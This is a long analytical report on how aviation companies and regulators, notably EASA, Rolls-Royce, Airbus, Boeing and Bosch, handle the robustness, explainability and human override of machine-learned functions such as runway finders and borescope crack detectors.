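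An average score over a test set mostly reflects the conditions that were easiest to photograph, so it can hide failures in other conditions. Suppose testers run the runway finder on 10,000 pictures, 300 of which show snow, and it is right on 99.5% of the clear pictures and 80% of the snowy ones. Its overall score is 98.9%, although it fails on one in five pictures in snow.

The threshold should come from the hazard analysis. In the earlier example, software that missed one crack in 100 left the risk at a tenth of the limit, so in bad conditions it could miss one in ten before the risk reached the limit. But oil that hides a crack from the software can hide it from the inspector too, so the inspector would also miss more cracks, which would use up part of that margin. How much depends on the oil, and only a trial with inspectors and dirty photographs could measure it.

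### Training data as the specification

Engineers can also make robustness easier to achieve by limiting the conditions in which a system operates. EASA asks them to define these conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* describes them for the whole system, and the *operational design domain* restates them for the learned part in much finer detail, including the range of brightness, the distance and angle to the runway, the width of the markings and the amount of dirt on the lens. Engineers use the operational design domain to plan the collection of training data and later to check the data that arrive in service. Aviation has always recorded operating conditions but, according to EASA, not formally enough for this purpose.

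The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) observes that training data become the specification, so selecting data is "tantamount to defining system requirements". Suppose software is trained to detect cracked engine blades, and all the photographs of cracked blades came from engines that fly over deserts, while those of sound blades came from elsewhere. The software could score well by treating dust as the sign of a crack. No engineer would write that requirement, and a reviewer would strike it out, but the data contain it. To find it, someone has to examine the photographs and ask what else differs between the two groups.

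Gaps are harder to find than bad examples because conditions combine. If the design domain lists ten conditions and engineers divide each into five bands, there are 5^10 combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. 100,000 photographs can cover at most about 1% of them. Many combinations will never occur or will not matter, but someone has to decide which. The AIA suggests filling gaps in rare cases with synthetic data from physics-based models. This helps where the physics is well known, but a simulation of snowfall, for example, includes only the effects its programmers thought of.

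Item 21 of Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework asks teams to state and justify how sparse the training data are and how that affects the output. For the borescope tool, Rolls-Royce answers that the data came from its sampling campaign and represent "variations across different levels". This answer describes what the data include but not where they are sparse, which the item asks for.

Rolls-Royce has also dealt with changing conditions by removing many of them. Inspectors use its tool to check high-pressure turbine blades while standing next to the aircraft, in heat, wind or rain. *Intelligent borescope method* describes special hardware and on-screen overlays that standardise the images by helping the operator bring the camera to the expected view, so the software doesn't have to cope with every possible angle. The software therefore depends on that equipment, and Rolls-Royce states that using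 the tools for another task would require new processing logic and retraining on different data. Limiting the conditions a tool must handle, and enforcing those limits with hardware, probably improves safety more than a broad claim of robustness does.

### Five checks on a working system

Conditions can still change after release, and items 16 to 20 of Aletheia call for five checks that run while the system is in use. In Rolls-Royce's diagram of the life cycle, the project team creates the checks, an integrity expert approves the system, and the team then deploys the checks "around decisions".

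**Plausible range (item 16).** A monitor compares each output with the range of likely outputs. The borescope tool's warnings about unexpected results also cover any that are "out of family", an engineer's term for a result unlike those of similar parts. This catches a measured crack longer than the blade. It cannot catch a missed crack, because "no crack" is the most common answer and always plausible. Monitoring the total number of cracks reported would be better at detecting missed cracks. If one part in 1,000 is cracked and the software has reported no cracks in 10,000 parts, the chance that none of those parts was cracked is about one in 22,000.

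**Stored tests (item 17).** The system repeatedly processes old or synthetic data for which people have already approved the answers. According to TechInformed, Rolls-Royce's engine analytics work through data from half a million flights every 12 minutes, and the company knows the right answer to ten decimal places. Lee Glazier, its head of digital integrity, argued that a malfunctioning system is almost certain to get some of those digits wrong. He is right about a corrupted file, a bad update or a failing processor. But the stored flights never change, so a frozen function that passed the test on the day of its release will keep passing it, even if engines have since begun to wear in a new way. The test can show that the function hasn't changed, but not that it still suits its job. It is more informative for a learning function, which can lose an old ability while acquiring a new one. For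 the borescope, the stored answers are the hand-processed batch, so they omit anything that the people who processed it overlooked.

Item 18 calls for independent assessment of a proportion of the same data by a separate, already approved method, which a person may carry out. For engine data, Rolls-Royce runs different algorithms and compares the results. The answer for the borescope tool is weaker. It lists comparing results with the benchmark set, testing accuracy, running the tool on unseen data, and checking that results repeat. These are sound tests before release, but none of them independently checks the tool's result on the engine being inspected. The inspector and the two operators may be the real safeguard, though a person who starts from the software's marks is not completely independent of the software.

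A small sample also takes a long time to reveal a rare fault. Suppose one part in 1,000 is cracked, the software has deteriorated and now misses one crack in ten, and the second method examines 5% of parts. On average, the sample then contains one missed crack for every 200,000 parts.

Under item 19, the system verifies that the right number of assessments took place. The borescope tool does this by warning when the count is low. But the operators turn the engine by hand, and if they photograph one blade twice and skip the one next to it, the count is still correct.

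**Intact data transfer (item 20).** Rolls-Royce suggests a checksum where appropriate. The sender calculates a short number from the data and sends it along, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two numbers. A 32-bit checksum has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of missing random damage. In the borescope answer, Rolls-Royce describes a structured format and a log file that records the results and which points people adjusted by hand, but mentions no checksum. The log helps an investigator afterwards, but it does not detect a file that changed in transit.

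### Faults that pass every check

The table applies the five checks, as Rolls-Royce words them, to eight faults.

| Fault | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| The software reports a crack longer than the blade | Plausible range |
| A faulty update changes the results for old photographs | Stored tests |
| The software misses damage that the approved method finds | Independent assessment, if the photograph is in the sample |
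| The operators skip a blade | Count of assessments |
| Part of a photograph goes missing on its way to storage | Intact data transfer |
| The operators photograph one blade twice and skip its neighbour | None |
| A smear on the lens hides a crack | None |
| The software and the approved method both miss a new kind of damage | None |

An alert inspector might notice the repeated blade or the smear, but the checks don't cover either. The independent assessment misses the smear because it uses the same bad photograph as the method it checks.

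The shared blind spot is the most serious of these faults. Suppose that the software and the checker each miss one crack in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same crack once in 10,000. Now suppose that half of the software's misses are hairline cracks under soot, and that the checker always misses those too. Both then miss about one crack in 200, which is 50 times worse, though each still catches 99 cracks in 100 when tested alone. The remedy is a checker that fails for different reasons, such as an ultrasonic probe instead of a second look at the same picture.

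The AIA recommends comparing new inputs with the training data, which none of the five checks does. It advises companies to track whether inputs fall within the range of the training set, watch for changes in the relationship between inputs and outputs, and alert people when the system meets something unfamiliar or its confidence drops. It says the system should then defer to a person or follow a fixed safety procedure. Checking the range is easy for a few sensor readings, but the range is hard to define for a photograph of 40,000 pixels, since a new kind of crack can consist entirely of familiar shades of grey.

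Rolls-Royce explains that the checks detect "drift" and will show only that something has gone wrong, not what. It has also never offered the free framework as a full route to certification. In UNSW BusinessThink's interview *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, Glazier describes it as the ethical one of six frameworks, with the other five meant to lead towards certifying AI. He also says the company has demonstrated that AI is as good as human inspectors, and in some cases better, at some manual inspections in dark rooms. The article contains no figures and does not describe the conditions of the comparison.

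### Learning assurance

Regulators need evidence before a product enters service, and checks on a running system cannot provide it. EASA therefore extends development assurance, the process certifiers accept for ordinary software, to machine learning under the name *learning assurance*. Learning assurance is a planned set of actions to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, works on data it was not trained on and is robust enough. EASA asks for robustness in "all foreseeable conditions", rather than the "all circumstances" that Thales quotes, and divides this requirement into numbered objectives.

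For the runway finder, the work would go roughly like this. The developers define the design domain and collect data that cover it. They train the function, then retrain it with some pictures replaced, some labels wrong or a different random starting point, to see whether training gives a stable result. Next they test it with the disturbances expected in flight, such as sensor noise, throughout the design domain, including its edges and corners. Separate tests cover adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Finally, they convert the function to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the main tests, because rounding and compression can change its answers.

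The test pictures must be new to the function. If the function fails and the engineers adjust it, the same pictures may no longer count as independent evidence, and EASA warns that the team may have to collect new ones.

EASA also asks developers to state in advance how far performance in service could fall below performance in testing, and then to verify that limit. Statistics gives a simple version for a finished function. Suppose that testers draw n pictures at random from the conditions the function will meet. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than t above the measured one, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality requires

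n = ln(20) / (2t²)

A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 test pictures, and a margin of a tenth of a point requires about 1.5 million. The formula holds only if the pictures come from the conditions the function will meet. If they were taken in summer and the aircraft flies in winter, the guarantee is void however many there are. This is why so much of learning assurance concerns the design domain and the data.

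EASA does not think these methods are ready for functions whose failure would be most dangerous. At first it will accept learned parts only below the two highest software grades, A and B, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, where the training data have no labels giving the right answers, it will start with grade D only. Its concept paper includes two worked examples, a runway-guidance system and an automatic taxiing system, developed with the companies Daedalean and Boeing.

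Developers also lack settled methods. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA sets objectives for the design domain and learning assurance but has no guidelines on the tools to meet them. EASA has funded research on this, and its *MLEAP Project* (2023) slides for industry sort the ways of assessing robustness into empirical (disturbing the input and observing the result), statistical (estimating a failure rate from a sample) and formal (proving a property).

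The borescope tool might avoid much of this work. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. The need for qualification could therefore depend on whether an inspector who approves the software's marks is verifying them independently. The case for independence would be much stronger if the inspector examined the photograph before seeing the marks.

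### The state of the rules in late 2026

In September 2026, EASA's requirements for AI were still guidance and proposals. EASA published its first formal rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's September list of recent work includes the first proposal but not the second.

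Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, an article for the aviation training industry, lists Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the FAA among the members of the group that helped develop the proposal. Boeing's engineers have probably had more influence on robustness through this group than through the company's own five principles, which it leaves undefined.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to AI that works with explicit rules. It also covers advanced automation, where the person in charge may be far away or absent. Robustness matters more there, because there may be nobody on the spot to take over when conditions change.

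The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed and has no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. It distinguishes functions that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation, favours starting with low-risk uses and relies on industry standards for technical methods.

The most important of those standards, ED-324, is the joint work of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, and had not appeared by June 2026. Britain's military air safety regulator, the MAA (2025), had already recommended that early uses of machine learning in military aircraft rely on models that stay fixed after training and work within a defined design domain. EASA can also proceed without the standard by applying its draft guidance to a single aircraft project through a certification review item, a document in which the agency and the manufacturer settle a question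 that the existing rules do not answer.

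## Explainability and traceability

Testing can show how often a learned function is right, but not why it gave a particular answer. If a crack-detection system flags a blade that looks sound, the inspector will want to know why, and so will the airline that has to pay for the repair. The companies respond by promising transparency, interpretability, explainability and traceability, and often treat the four as the same thing.

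### Four words that come apart

*Transparency* means disclosing that a system exists, what it is for, what data went into it and what its limits are. *Interpretability* is a property of the model itself, and means that a person can follow how it gets from input to output. *Explainability* means being able to give reasons for an output, and *traceability* means keeping records.

A system can have any one of transparency, interpretability, traceability and explainability without the others. A company could publish every weight in a neural network without making its answers easier to understand. A written rule to report any dark line longer than a millimetre is easy to interpret, but it isn't traceable if nobody recorded who chose a millimetre, or on what evidence. A neural network whose internals are hidden can't be interpreted, but it is traceable if it has a complete log. Software that highlights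 the pixels with the most influence on an answer explains something about the network but doesn't make it easier to interpret.

Thales separates the terms most carefully. It borrows IBM's distinction between giving reasons for a model's outputs and understanding its inner workings. It also quotes two definitions of transparency. Under the first, from an international standard, appropriate information must reach the relevant stakeholders. Under the second, from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, people affected by a system must be able to understand its outcomes. A good data sheet could meet the first definition without helping those people understand the outcomes.

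Other documents do not clearly distinguish explainability, transparency and traceability. Airbus says it takes responsibility for its AI "by designing transparent and explainable systems", and it lists the ability to understand a system as part of human oversight. Bosch wants "safe, robust, and explainable" products but does not define "explainable". The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) combines transparency and traceability in one principle, which it explains as the use of "explainable and auditable methods". Rolls-Royce also puts the two under one heading, but none of the four items there requires the reasons behind a single output.

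Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman promise traceability as their main customer, the US Department of Defense, defines it, which covers more than record-keeping. The department's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)* (2022) asks personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology". This comes close to interpretability, although "appropriate" can be read in many ways. According to Lockheed Martin's *Pioneer Innovative Products*, a committee of AI ethics advisers is responsible for ensuring that the company's AI is explainable and transparent. Northrop Grumman has built tools that keep an unalterable log of where data came from, according to Defense Advancement's *Northrop Grumman AI Development Aligns with U.S. DoD Ethics Principles*. Such a log could help show that somebody had swapped a training photograph, but not why a network classified a cracked blade as sound.

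### Who needs the explanation

Most of the lists include a commitment to explainable AI but don't specify who it should be explainable to. EASA distinguishes two groups. Engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators need to understand the design in depth, while pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need to understand how the system reached the result they are given.

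A certifier asks about the model as a whole, before anyone relies on it. EASA wants explanations at this stage to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find leftover bias, and help show that the model does nothing its designers didn't intend. For example, the crack finder described earlier, which learned to treat desert dust as the sign of a crack, scores well on test photographs where dust and cracks also appear together. An engineer could find the flaw by highlighting the influential pixels in fifty of those photographs and seeing that they show dust. EASA also mentions methods that work on the whole network, such as generating the image that most strongly activates one part of it.

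The operator has less time and a narrower question. An explanation can have too little detail to help or too much to absorb, so EASA asks designers to set the level of detail according to the task, the user's experience and the urgency. If an AI system can lower the landing gear, the crew should know before it does so, because the aircraft will fly differently afterwards. EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations in time-critical situations, where pilots have to rely on what they learned about the system in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

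Operators need explanations mainly at the middle levels of automation. EASA expects no special explanations from AI that only sharpens an existing traffic display. It does expect them from an assistant that recommends a diversion airport, and from a largely independent system whose supervisor must be able to override it. It expects none for a fully autonomous aircraft, which has no operator to receive them. Engineers, certifiers and investigators need explanations at every level.

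Accident investigators can wait for an answer, but they must be able to reconstruct events. EASA therefore wants recording to start automatically, no later than the AI does, and to preserve the order of inputs and outputs. The record should also show when the crew and the system stopped working together properly, which may require voice recordings or images of the operator's actions. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and hold its data for a long time without power. The Aerospace Industries Association adds that companies should store the training data and the model for the product's whole life, as they do source code.

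Good records can also help investigators explain a failure later. Suppose the runway finder steers an aircraft off the centreline. If the function was frozen, and investigators have its exact version and the camera images, they can rerun it on those images, remove the smear, and see whether the computed centreline moves. They can test the shadow, the snow or the faded paint the same way. This is harder if the function kept learning in service, because they need the version that existed at that moment. Some AI also gives different outputs for the same input, and to replay it they also need the random numbers it used.

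A passenger turned away by a passport gate has no use for any of this, or for a message such as "Similarity score 0.61". They need an explanation they can act on, such as "Your face was in shadow, so step forward or go to the officer on the left." Only Thales names affected individuals as people who should be able to understand outcomes. Bosch lets people appeal against a decision it has delegated to a machine but does not promise them the reasons, which makes an appeal hard to argue. Continental wants employees to be told, where appropriate, that AI is in use at work, which is transparency but not explanation.

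The table shows the audiences that need explanations, records or information about how a system works, according to each text. "Named" means the text mentions the audience or its task, and "implied" means a broader phrase in the text would include it.

| Text | Certifier | Operator | Investigator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, six principles | absent | implied | absent | absent |
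| Boeing, article with five principles | absent | implied | absent | absent |
| Thales, 2026 paper | implied | implied | implied | named |
| Rolls-Royce, Aletheia 2.0 | implied | implied | named | implied |
| Bosch, code in brief | absent | absent | absent | implied |
| Aerospace Industries Association, *AI Flight Plan* | named | named | named | absent |
| Department of Defense, five principles | absent | implied | implied | absent |

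The AIA covers the three professional audiences best, perhaps because its member companies already deal with all three. Rolls-Royce uses "certifier" to mean whoever reviews and signs off the product, and that person may well be a colleague.

### Opening the box or testing it from outside

Rolls-Royce takes the clearest position against examining an algorithm's inner workings. The company says its framework works "without scrutinising an algorithm" because it judges the inputs and outputs. It gives two reasons for leaving the "black box" closed. The contents are always changing, and they are often where a company's intellectual property is created. The first reason doesn't apply to a function that engineers froze after training, which is the kind regulators are most willing to approve. The second is a good reason to keep the workings from competitors, but a weak one for withholding them from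 a regulator, who can examine them in confidence.

A better defence of using software whose workings can't be explained is that airlines already rely on inspectors without knowing how their brains recognise cracks. An airline tests an inspector's eyesight, looks at past results and has a colleague check some of the work, and the five checks in Aletheia treat software in much the same way. These checks can reveal a fault but not its cause. Rolls-Royce tries to fill this gap by having teams record where algorithms and training data came from for "Root Cause Analysis", so it relies on traceability where other companies promise explanation.

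Thales recommends building critical systems with hybrid AI and self-explainable AI. *Hybrid AI* combines machine learning with explicitly written logic. In a hybrid runway finder, a neural network might locate the painted markings and ordinary geometry might then calculate the centreline. Engineers could check the geometry line by line, and after a mistake they could tell whether the network misplaced a marking or the calculation went wrong. They still couldn't explain why the network mistook a patch of snow for paint. *Self-explainable AI* is meant to make its decisions understandable and justifiable to people. A self-explainable crack finder might trace the outline of a suspected crack, measure it, and report a crack only if the outline is longer than a millimetre. The length would then be the actual reason for the report, though engineers might still not know why the software traced the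 outline as it did. Thales has worked on explainable learning for critical systems since 2018 through DEEL, a French and Canadian research project.

The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) calls the ability to trace, explain and audit outputs essential in an industry where reasoning can be "a matter of life and death". A few pages later it concedes that explaining neural networks is much more complex than explaining older models and in some cases may be impossible. In its advice on choosing a model, it includes explainability in a long list of constraints, alongside cost, licensing and storage, and classes it as a subjective criterion, unlike accuracy. These positions are compatible only if companies refuse to use an unexplainable model wherever someone needs an explanation, which the AIA does not tell them to do. Tarascio and Benson of Lockheed Martin came closer to that advice in *Building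 public trust in responsible AI* (2020). They wrote that some missions may not suit deep networks whose inner relationships nobody can explain precisely, and pointed to predictive maintenance as a use where a wrong prediction matters less.

Boeing names explainability as a principle but describes two other practices. Its models withhold responses when data are lacking, and its systems aim to link every response to a trusted source. For an AI office assistant, the link may be more useful than an explanation. A mechanic who asks for a torque setting can check it against the linked manual page. The link protects only a mechanic who reads the page, since software can cite the right page and still get the number wrong. The practice doesn't carry over to a system that looks for cracks in photographs of turbine blades, because a photograph has no page to link to.

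Several companies value explanation because it makes people trust AI. "If AI is a black box, then people won't trust it," Bosch's technology chief, Michael Bolle, said in the company's *AI code of practice*, and Boeing's chief AI and data officer told a Boeing writer that trust drives adoption. But trust is the wrong thing to maximise, because a useful explanation makes people trust the system less when it is wrong. EASA points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise the user's trust.

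### From explanation to safety

The argument that explanations make a system safer assumes that (1) the explanation is faithful, meaning it shows what actually produced the output, (2) the person understands it, and (3) the person then acts better than they would without it. If any of these assumptions fails, the benefit disappears, and even moderate losses at each step add up. As an invented example, suppose the software gives 100 wrong answers. The explanation exposes the mistake in 80 of them, and the inspector recognises 70% of those and overrules the software in 90% of the cases they recognise. About 50 wrong answers still get through.

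An explanation of a simple function can be exactly faithful to how it works. For example, the crack finder adds up weighted pixels and reports a crack if the total is above zero. If a dark line contributes 2.2, the soot beside it 1.1 and the rest of the picture −0.3, the total is 3, and those three numbers fully explain the result. A reader can also see from them that the software counts soot as evidence of a crack.

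Neural networks need an indirect method of explanation. A common one changes each part of the picture slightly and measures how much the score changes. Suppose a network's score is min(1, a + b), the smaller of 1 and a + b, where a measures a dark line and b measures soot. If a and b are both 1, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Lowering a to 0.9 reduces the sum to 1.9, but the score is still 1. The same happens with b. A tool that relies on small changes would therefore report that neither the line nor the soot matters, although removing both would lower the score to 0.

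Engineers can test whether the software relied on the highlighted area by covering it with a patch of clean metal and running the picture again. If the software still reports a crack, it was relying on something else. They can also scramble the network's weights and redraw the highlights. If the highlights hardly change, they were only tracing edges in the photograph and had little to do with what the network had learned.

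EASA hopes to make explainability measurable by breaking it into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Validity is the closest to faithfulness but gets the least guidance, a single sentence telling the developer to ensure it, while timeliness gets more than a page. EASA describes explanation methods as a key area of current research, so it may not yet have more guidance to give. Airbus, Boeing and Bosch publish no test of faithfulness alongside their promises either.

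Highlights show where in a photograph the software found its evidence, but not how it interpreted that evidence. An inspector who sees a bright patch over a scratch may assume that because the software looked in the right place, it judged the scratch correctly. EASA asks for more than a clear display. The user must perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of the task and be able to carry out the intended action. A developer could test understanding by showing inspectors some of the software's answers with explanations, then asking them to predict its answers for new photographs. If they predict no better than colleagues who saw the answers without explanations, the explanations did not help them understand the software.

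EASA notes that users who trust a system may accept shorter explanations, and it wants users to be able to choose how detailed the explanations are, where the design allows. An inspector who trusts the software too much would then see the least evidence against it.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. Suppose that, in a trial deliberately stocked with hard cases, the software passes 1,000 blades as sound and 50 of them are cracked. The inspector can agree with the software or send a blade for a second look.

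| | Sound blades sent back needlessly | Cracked blades accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 59 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 5 of 950 | 45 of 50 | 50 |

In this invented example, an explanation cuts mistakes by 15% but lets more cracked blades back into service, because it makes the inspector agree with the software more often. A trial has to count the two kinds of mistake separately, and the software has to be wrong often enough in the trial for the difference to appear. The companies that promise explainability do not report such a trial with their principles, so the claim that their explanations improve safety remains an assumption.

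### The case for a well-tested opaque part

An opponent of explainability can go further and argue that it costs lives. Imagine two crack finders. The opaque one misses one crack in 200. The explainable one, limited to a simpler method, misses one in 100. Let m be the share of cracks the software misses and h the share of those that the inspector also misses. The share that gets past both is m × h, so the explainable version is safer only if

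h(explainable) / h(opaque) < m(opaque) / m(explainable) = 1/2

If the inspector misses one in 100 of the opaque software's mistakes, the explanations must cut that to below one in 200 for the explainable version to be safer. If there is no inspector, or no time to read the explanations, the same share of mistakes goes uncaught in both versions and the opaque one is safer. A passenger on that aircraft would presumably prefer it. EASA's own position gives the opponent some support, since it says that tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs, regardless of how they work internally.

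The reply is that the figure of one in 200 comes from a set of test photographs, and the software that detected dust would also have had an excellent figure on its own test set. The inspector's limited time is irrelevant, because an engineer received the explanation that exposed the problem months before release. Very rare failures strengthen the reply, because no affordable test can reveal them and a certifier needs other evidence. When an opaque part does fail, its makers may not know what to repair, or whether the same fault could occur in other conditions.

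Whether an explainable component performs worse than one that isn't explainable depends on the task, and a manufacturer can find out by building both. If the explainable version does perform worse, an explanation alone cannot make up for poor performance. EASA puts learning assurance first and calls explainability "impractical" without confidence in the model's performance.

When a component is opaque, there is a strong case for not providing explanations to an operator who can't use them, but only a weak case for not providing them to the people who build, approve and investigate the system. A manufacturer could reasonably fit the better, opaque crack finder if its engineers had probed it before release and kept the records needed to examine it afterwards.

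### A requirement that can fail

"Explainable" on its own gives a tester nothing to measure. A requirement for the crack finder, built on EASA's attributes and again with invented numbers, might read:

- When the software reports a crack, it shall outline the area it relied on. Covering that area shall change the answer in at least 95% of test photographs, and covering an equal area elsewhere in no more than 5%.
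- When the software reports no crack, it shall mark every part of the blade that it could not assess and state its confidence in the rest.
- After the standard training course, inspectors shall predict the software's answers on new photographs correctly at least 85% of the time, with ten seconds for each.
- In a controlled trial, inspectors who see the explanations shall accept fewer of the software's wrong answers than inspectors who see the answers alone, and shall reject no more of its right ones.
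- The system shall store each photograph, the model version, the output, the confidence and any change the inspector made, for the life of the engine. An engineer shall be able to reproduce any output from that record.

The second item is there because the dangerous answer is "no crack", and the software can't outline a crack it hasn't found. The best it can do is report which areas it couldn't inspect, such as a corner under soot.

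The fourth item is the most expensive. Suppose inspectors accept 80% of wrong answers when the software gives no explanation, and the developer hopes explanations will reduce this to 60%. The trial needs about 80 wrong answers in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference, and more if a few inspectors make most of the decisions. Software that errs once in 100 photographs would need about 8,000 photographs to produce 80 mistakes, so the organisers will have to collect mistakes and plant them. They can't plant too many, because an inspector who notices that the software is making more mistakes than usual will start checking everything.

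## Human oversight and override

An explanation helps an operator only if the operator can still change the outcome. Most of the companies promise this in some form, usually as "human oversight". That term also covers checks made after the system has acted, so a company that promises oversight has not promised that anyone can step in. For example, an engineer who reviews a month of records from an emergency braking system is overseeing it, but can't override the decisions recorded there. The review may still save lives, because the engineer can correct a threshold in every car of that model.

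### The same labels for different powers

Bosch and the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) both classify AI by the role people play in its decisions. They use two of the same labels but give them different meanings.

For Bosch, "human-in-the-loop" means that the system makes decisions and people can change them at any time. Its example is a parking assistant, where the driver can take the wheel. "Human-on-the-loop" means that engineers set the limits during design, the AI decides alone, and people check afterwards whether it stayed within those limits. Bosch's example is emergency braking, with "no scope for human intervention" in the decision itself.

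The Aerospace Industries Association calls a system "human-in-the-loop" if the AI may recommend or do part of the work but a person makes the final decision. In what it calls a "human-on-the-loop" system, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can step in.

| What people can do | Bosch's label | AIA's label |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with the AI's output as advice | Human-in-command | Human-in-the-loop |
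| Watch the AI act and step in | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop |
| Set limits beforehand and check afterwards | Human-on-the-loop | Fully autonomous operation (nearest match) |

The AIA's paper and Bosch's code define "human-on-the-loop" differently. If an aircraft maker ordered a "human-on-the-loop" collision-avoidance function from a car supplier, a buyer who had read the AIA's paper would expect the crew to have a way to stop the function. A supplier following Bosch's code could deliver one that nobody can stop.

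Bosch says that people keep control under all three of its approaches, and that no AI decision affecting people should be made "without a human arbiter". That promise fits emergency braking loosely at best, because the only possible arbiter is the engineer who chose the limits months earlier. Bosch also allows appeals against delegated decisions. An appeal can help a rejected job applicant, because a manager can reconsider the application the following week, but it does little for a driver whose car braked for a shadow and was hit from behind.

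The AIA reserves full autonomy for low-risk, well-defined tasks and for settings where nobody can intervene in real time. This puts a seat-back film menu, where little can go wrong, in the same category as a spacecraft landing on Mars, which must run alone because radio signals take minutes to arrive. A mistake could destroy the spacecraft, so it needs far more evidence before launch than the menu does. The AIA also expects flight control to keep a human in the loop, but its own definitions would class an ordinary autopilot, which flies while pilots watch, as on the loop.

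### Airbus's clause and Boeing's two words

Airbus makes the most explicit promise. It says human oversight includes the ability to understand, supervise and control the design and operation of AI systems, to detect departures from intended behaviour, and to "override AI decisions when necessary". Override depends on detection, because a person who can't tell that something is wrong has no reason to intervene. But Airbus doesn't say who holds these powers, how quickly they must work, or who or what judges when an override is necessary. If the software made that judgement, it could block a pilot's override.

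Boeing does not define human oversight. The article that mentions it says that technology should enhance human capability, not replace it, and describes future AI agents that perform tasks autonomously "under human supervision". One of its pictures shows a test aircraft taxiing by itself with pilots on board. These examples suggest a person who watches and can step in, but the term "human oversight" alone could also cover a manager's review of monthly reports.

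### "People can override it, so it is safe"

A promise of human control supports a claim of safety only if several unstated premises hold. The person must notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, and still have time to act. They must also have the authority and skill to act, and a safer action must be available.

A pilot may not be able to correct an error in the function that finds the runway in a camera image. In cloud, the pilot may not notice the function drifting off the centreline, or may notice and blame the crosswind. The pilot may see the mistake only two seconds before touchdown. A junior pilot may hesitate to overrule a captain who trusts the system, and a crew that rarely lands by hand may have lost some of the skill needed to take over. If the aircraft has no fuel left, it can't climb away and try again, however quickly the crew reacts.

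Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person notices in 95% of cases and that each of the other four premises also holds 95% of the time, independently. All five then hold in 0.95^5, or about 77%, of cases, and the override fails in the other 23%. It therefore reduces the rate of harm by a factor of a little over four. That is useful, but an override like this could not make up the difference between the FAA's limits for major and catastrophic failures, because the catastrophic limit is 10,000 times stricter.

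The premise about time has an exact form:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the start of the problem to the last moment when the action would still work, which comes well before the crash.

A car at 50 km/h covers about 13.9 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a pedestrian and press the brake travels about 21 metres before the car begins to slow. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, takes another 12 metres. If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car is still doing about 40 km/h when it hits them. An automatic system that starts braking after 0.2 seconds stops the car in about 15 metres, but it would be no faster than the driver if it had to wait for the driver's consent.

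### Where override helps and where it hurts

Requiring a person's approval for emergency braking is therefore a bad idea. Being able to cancel it is still useful, because the system can also brake when there is no obstacle. Many cars let the driver cancel by pressing the accelerator hard. But if a driver at 100 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to respond to false braking, the car has already slowed by about 43 km/h, and a lorry that was keeping pace behind is 9 metres closer. Engineers can do more in advance, for example by limiting how hard the car brakes until a second sensor confirms the obstacle.

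Flight-envelope protection is a harder case. This software keeps an aircraft within set limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. In normal operation, Airbus's modern airliners stay within the limits whatever the pilot does with the control stick. On a Boeing 777 or 787, a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past them. The Airbus design helps a crew that suddenly sees a hill ahead, because the pilot can pull the stick fully back without fear of stalling.

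Computers that override pilots can cause harm when their sensors are wrong. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze as it climbed away from Bilbao. Because the two frozen sensors agreed, the computers disregarded the correct one and pushed the nose down against the pilots' commands. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later ended the problem by switching off one of the units that supplied the computers with air data, which disabled the automatic protection that had pushed the nose down. They had time to work this out because they were high up. Near the ground, switching off the unit would probably have come too late.

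Automatic ground-collision avoidance lets the machine override the pilot. Lockheed Martin's F-16 fighter can roll upright and pull up by itself when it is about to hit the ground, often because the pilot has passed out in a tight turn and can neither consent nor take over. A conscious pilot may be flying low on purpose, so the system waits until almost the last moment to act, and the pilot can cancel it. The system has saved some pilots' lives, but others might refuse to fly with it if they couldn't cancel it.

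In all three cases, the machine should act without permission when a person would be too slow, but a person should be able to cancel the action when they may know something the machine doesn't. The AIA suggests "mandatory human approval for critical decisions" as one possible safeguard, but requiring approval for emergency braking would lead to deaths.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people on board in 2018 and 2019, although the pilots could override the function that pushed the nose down. That function followed a few written rules, with no machine learning, and an engineer could have explained every command it gave.

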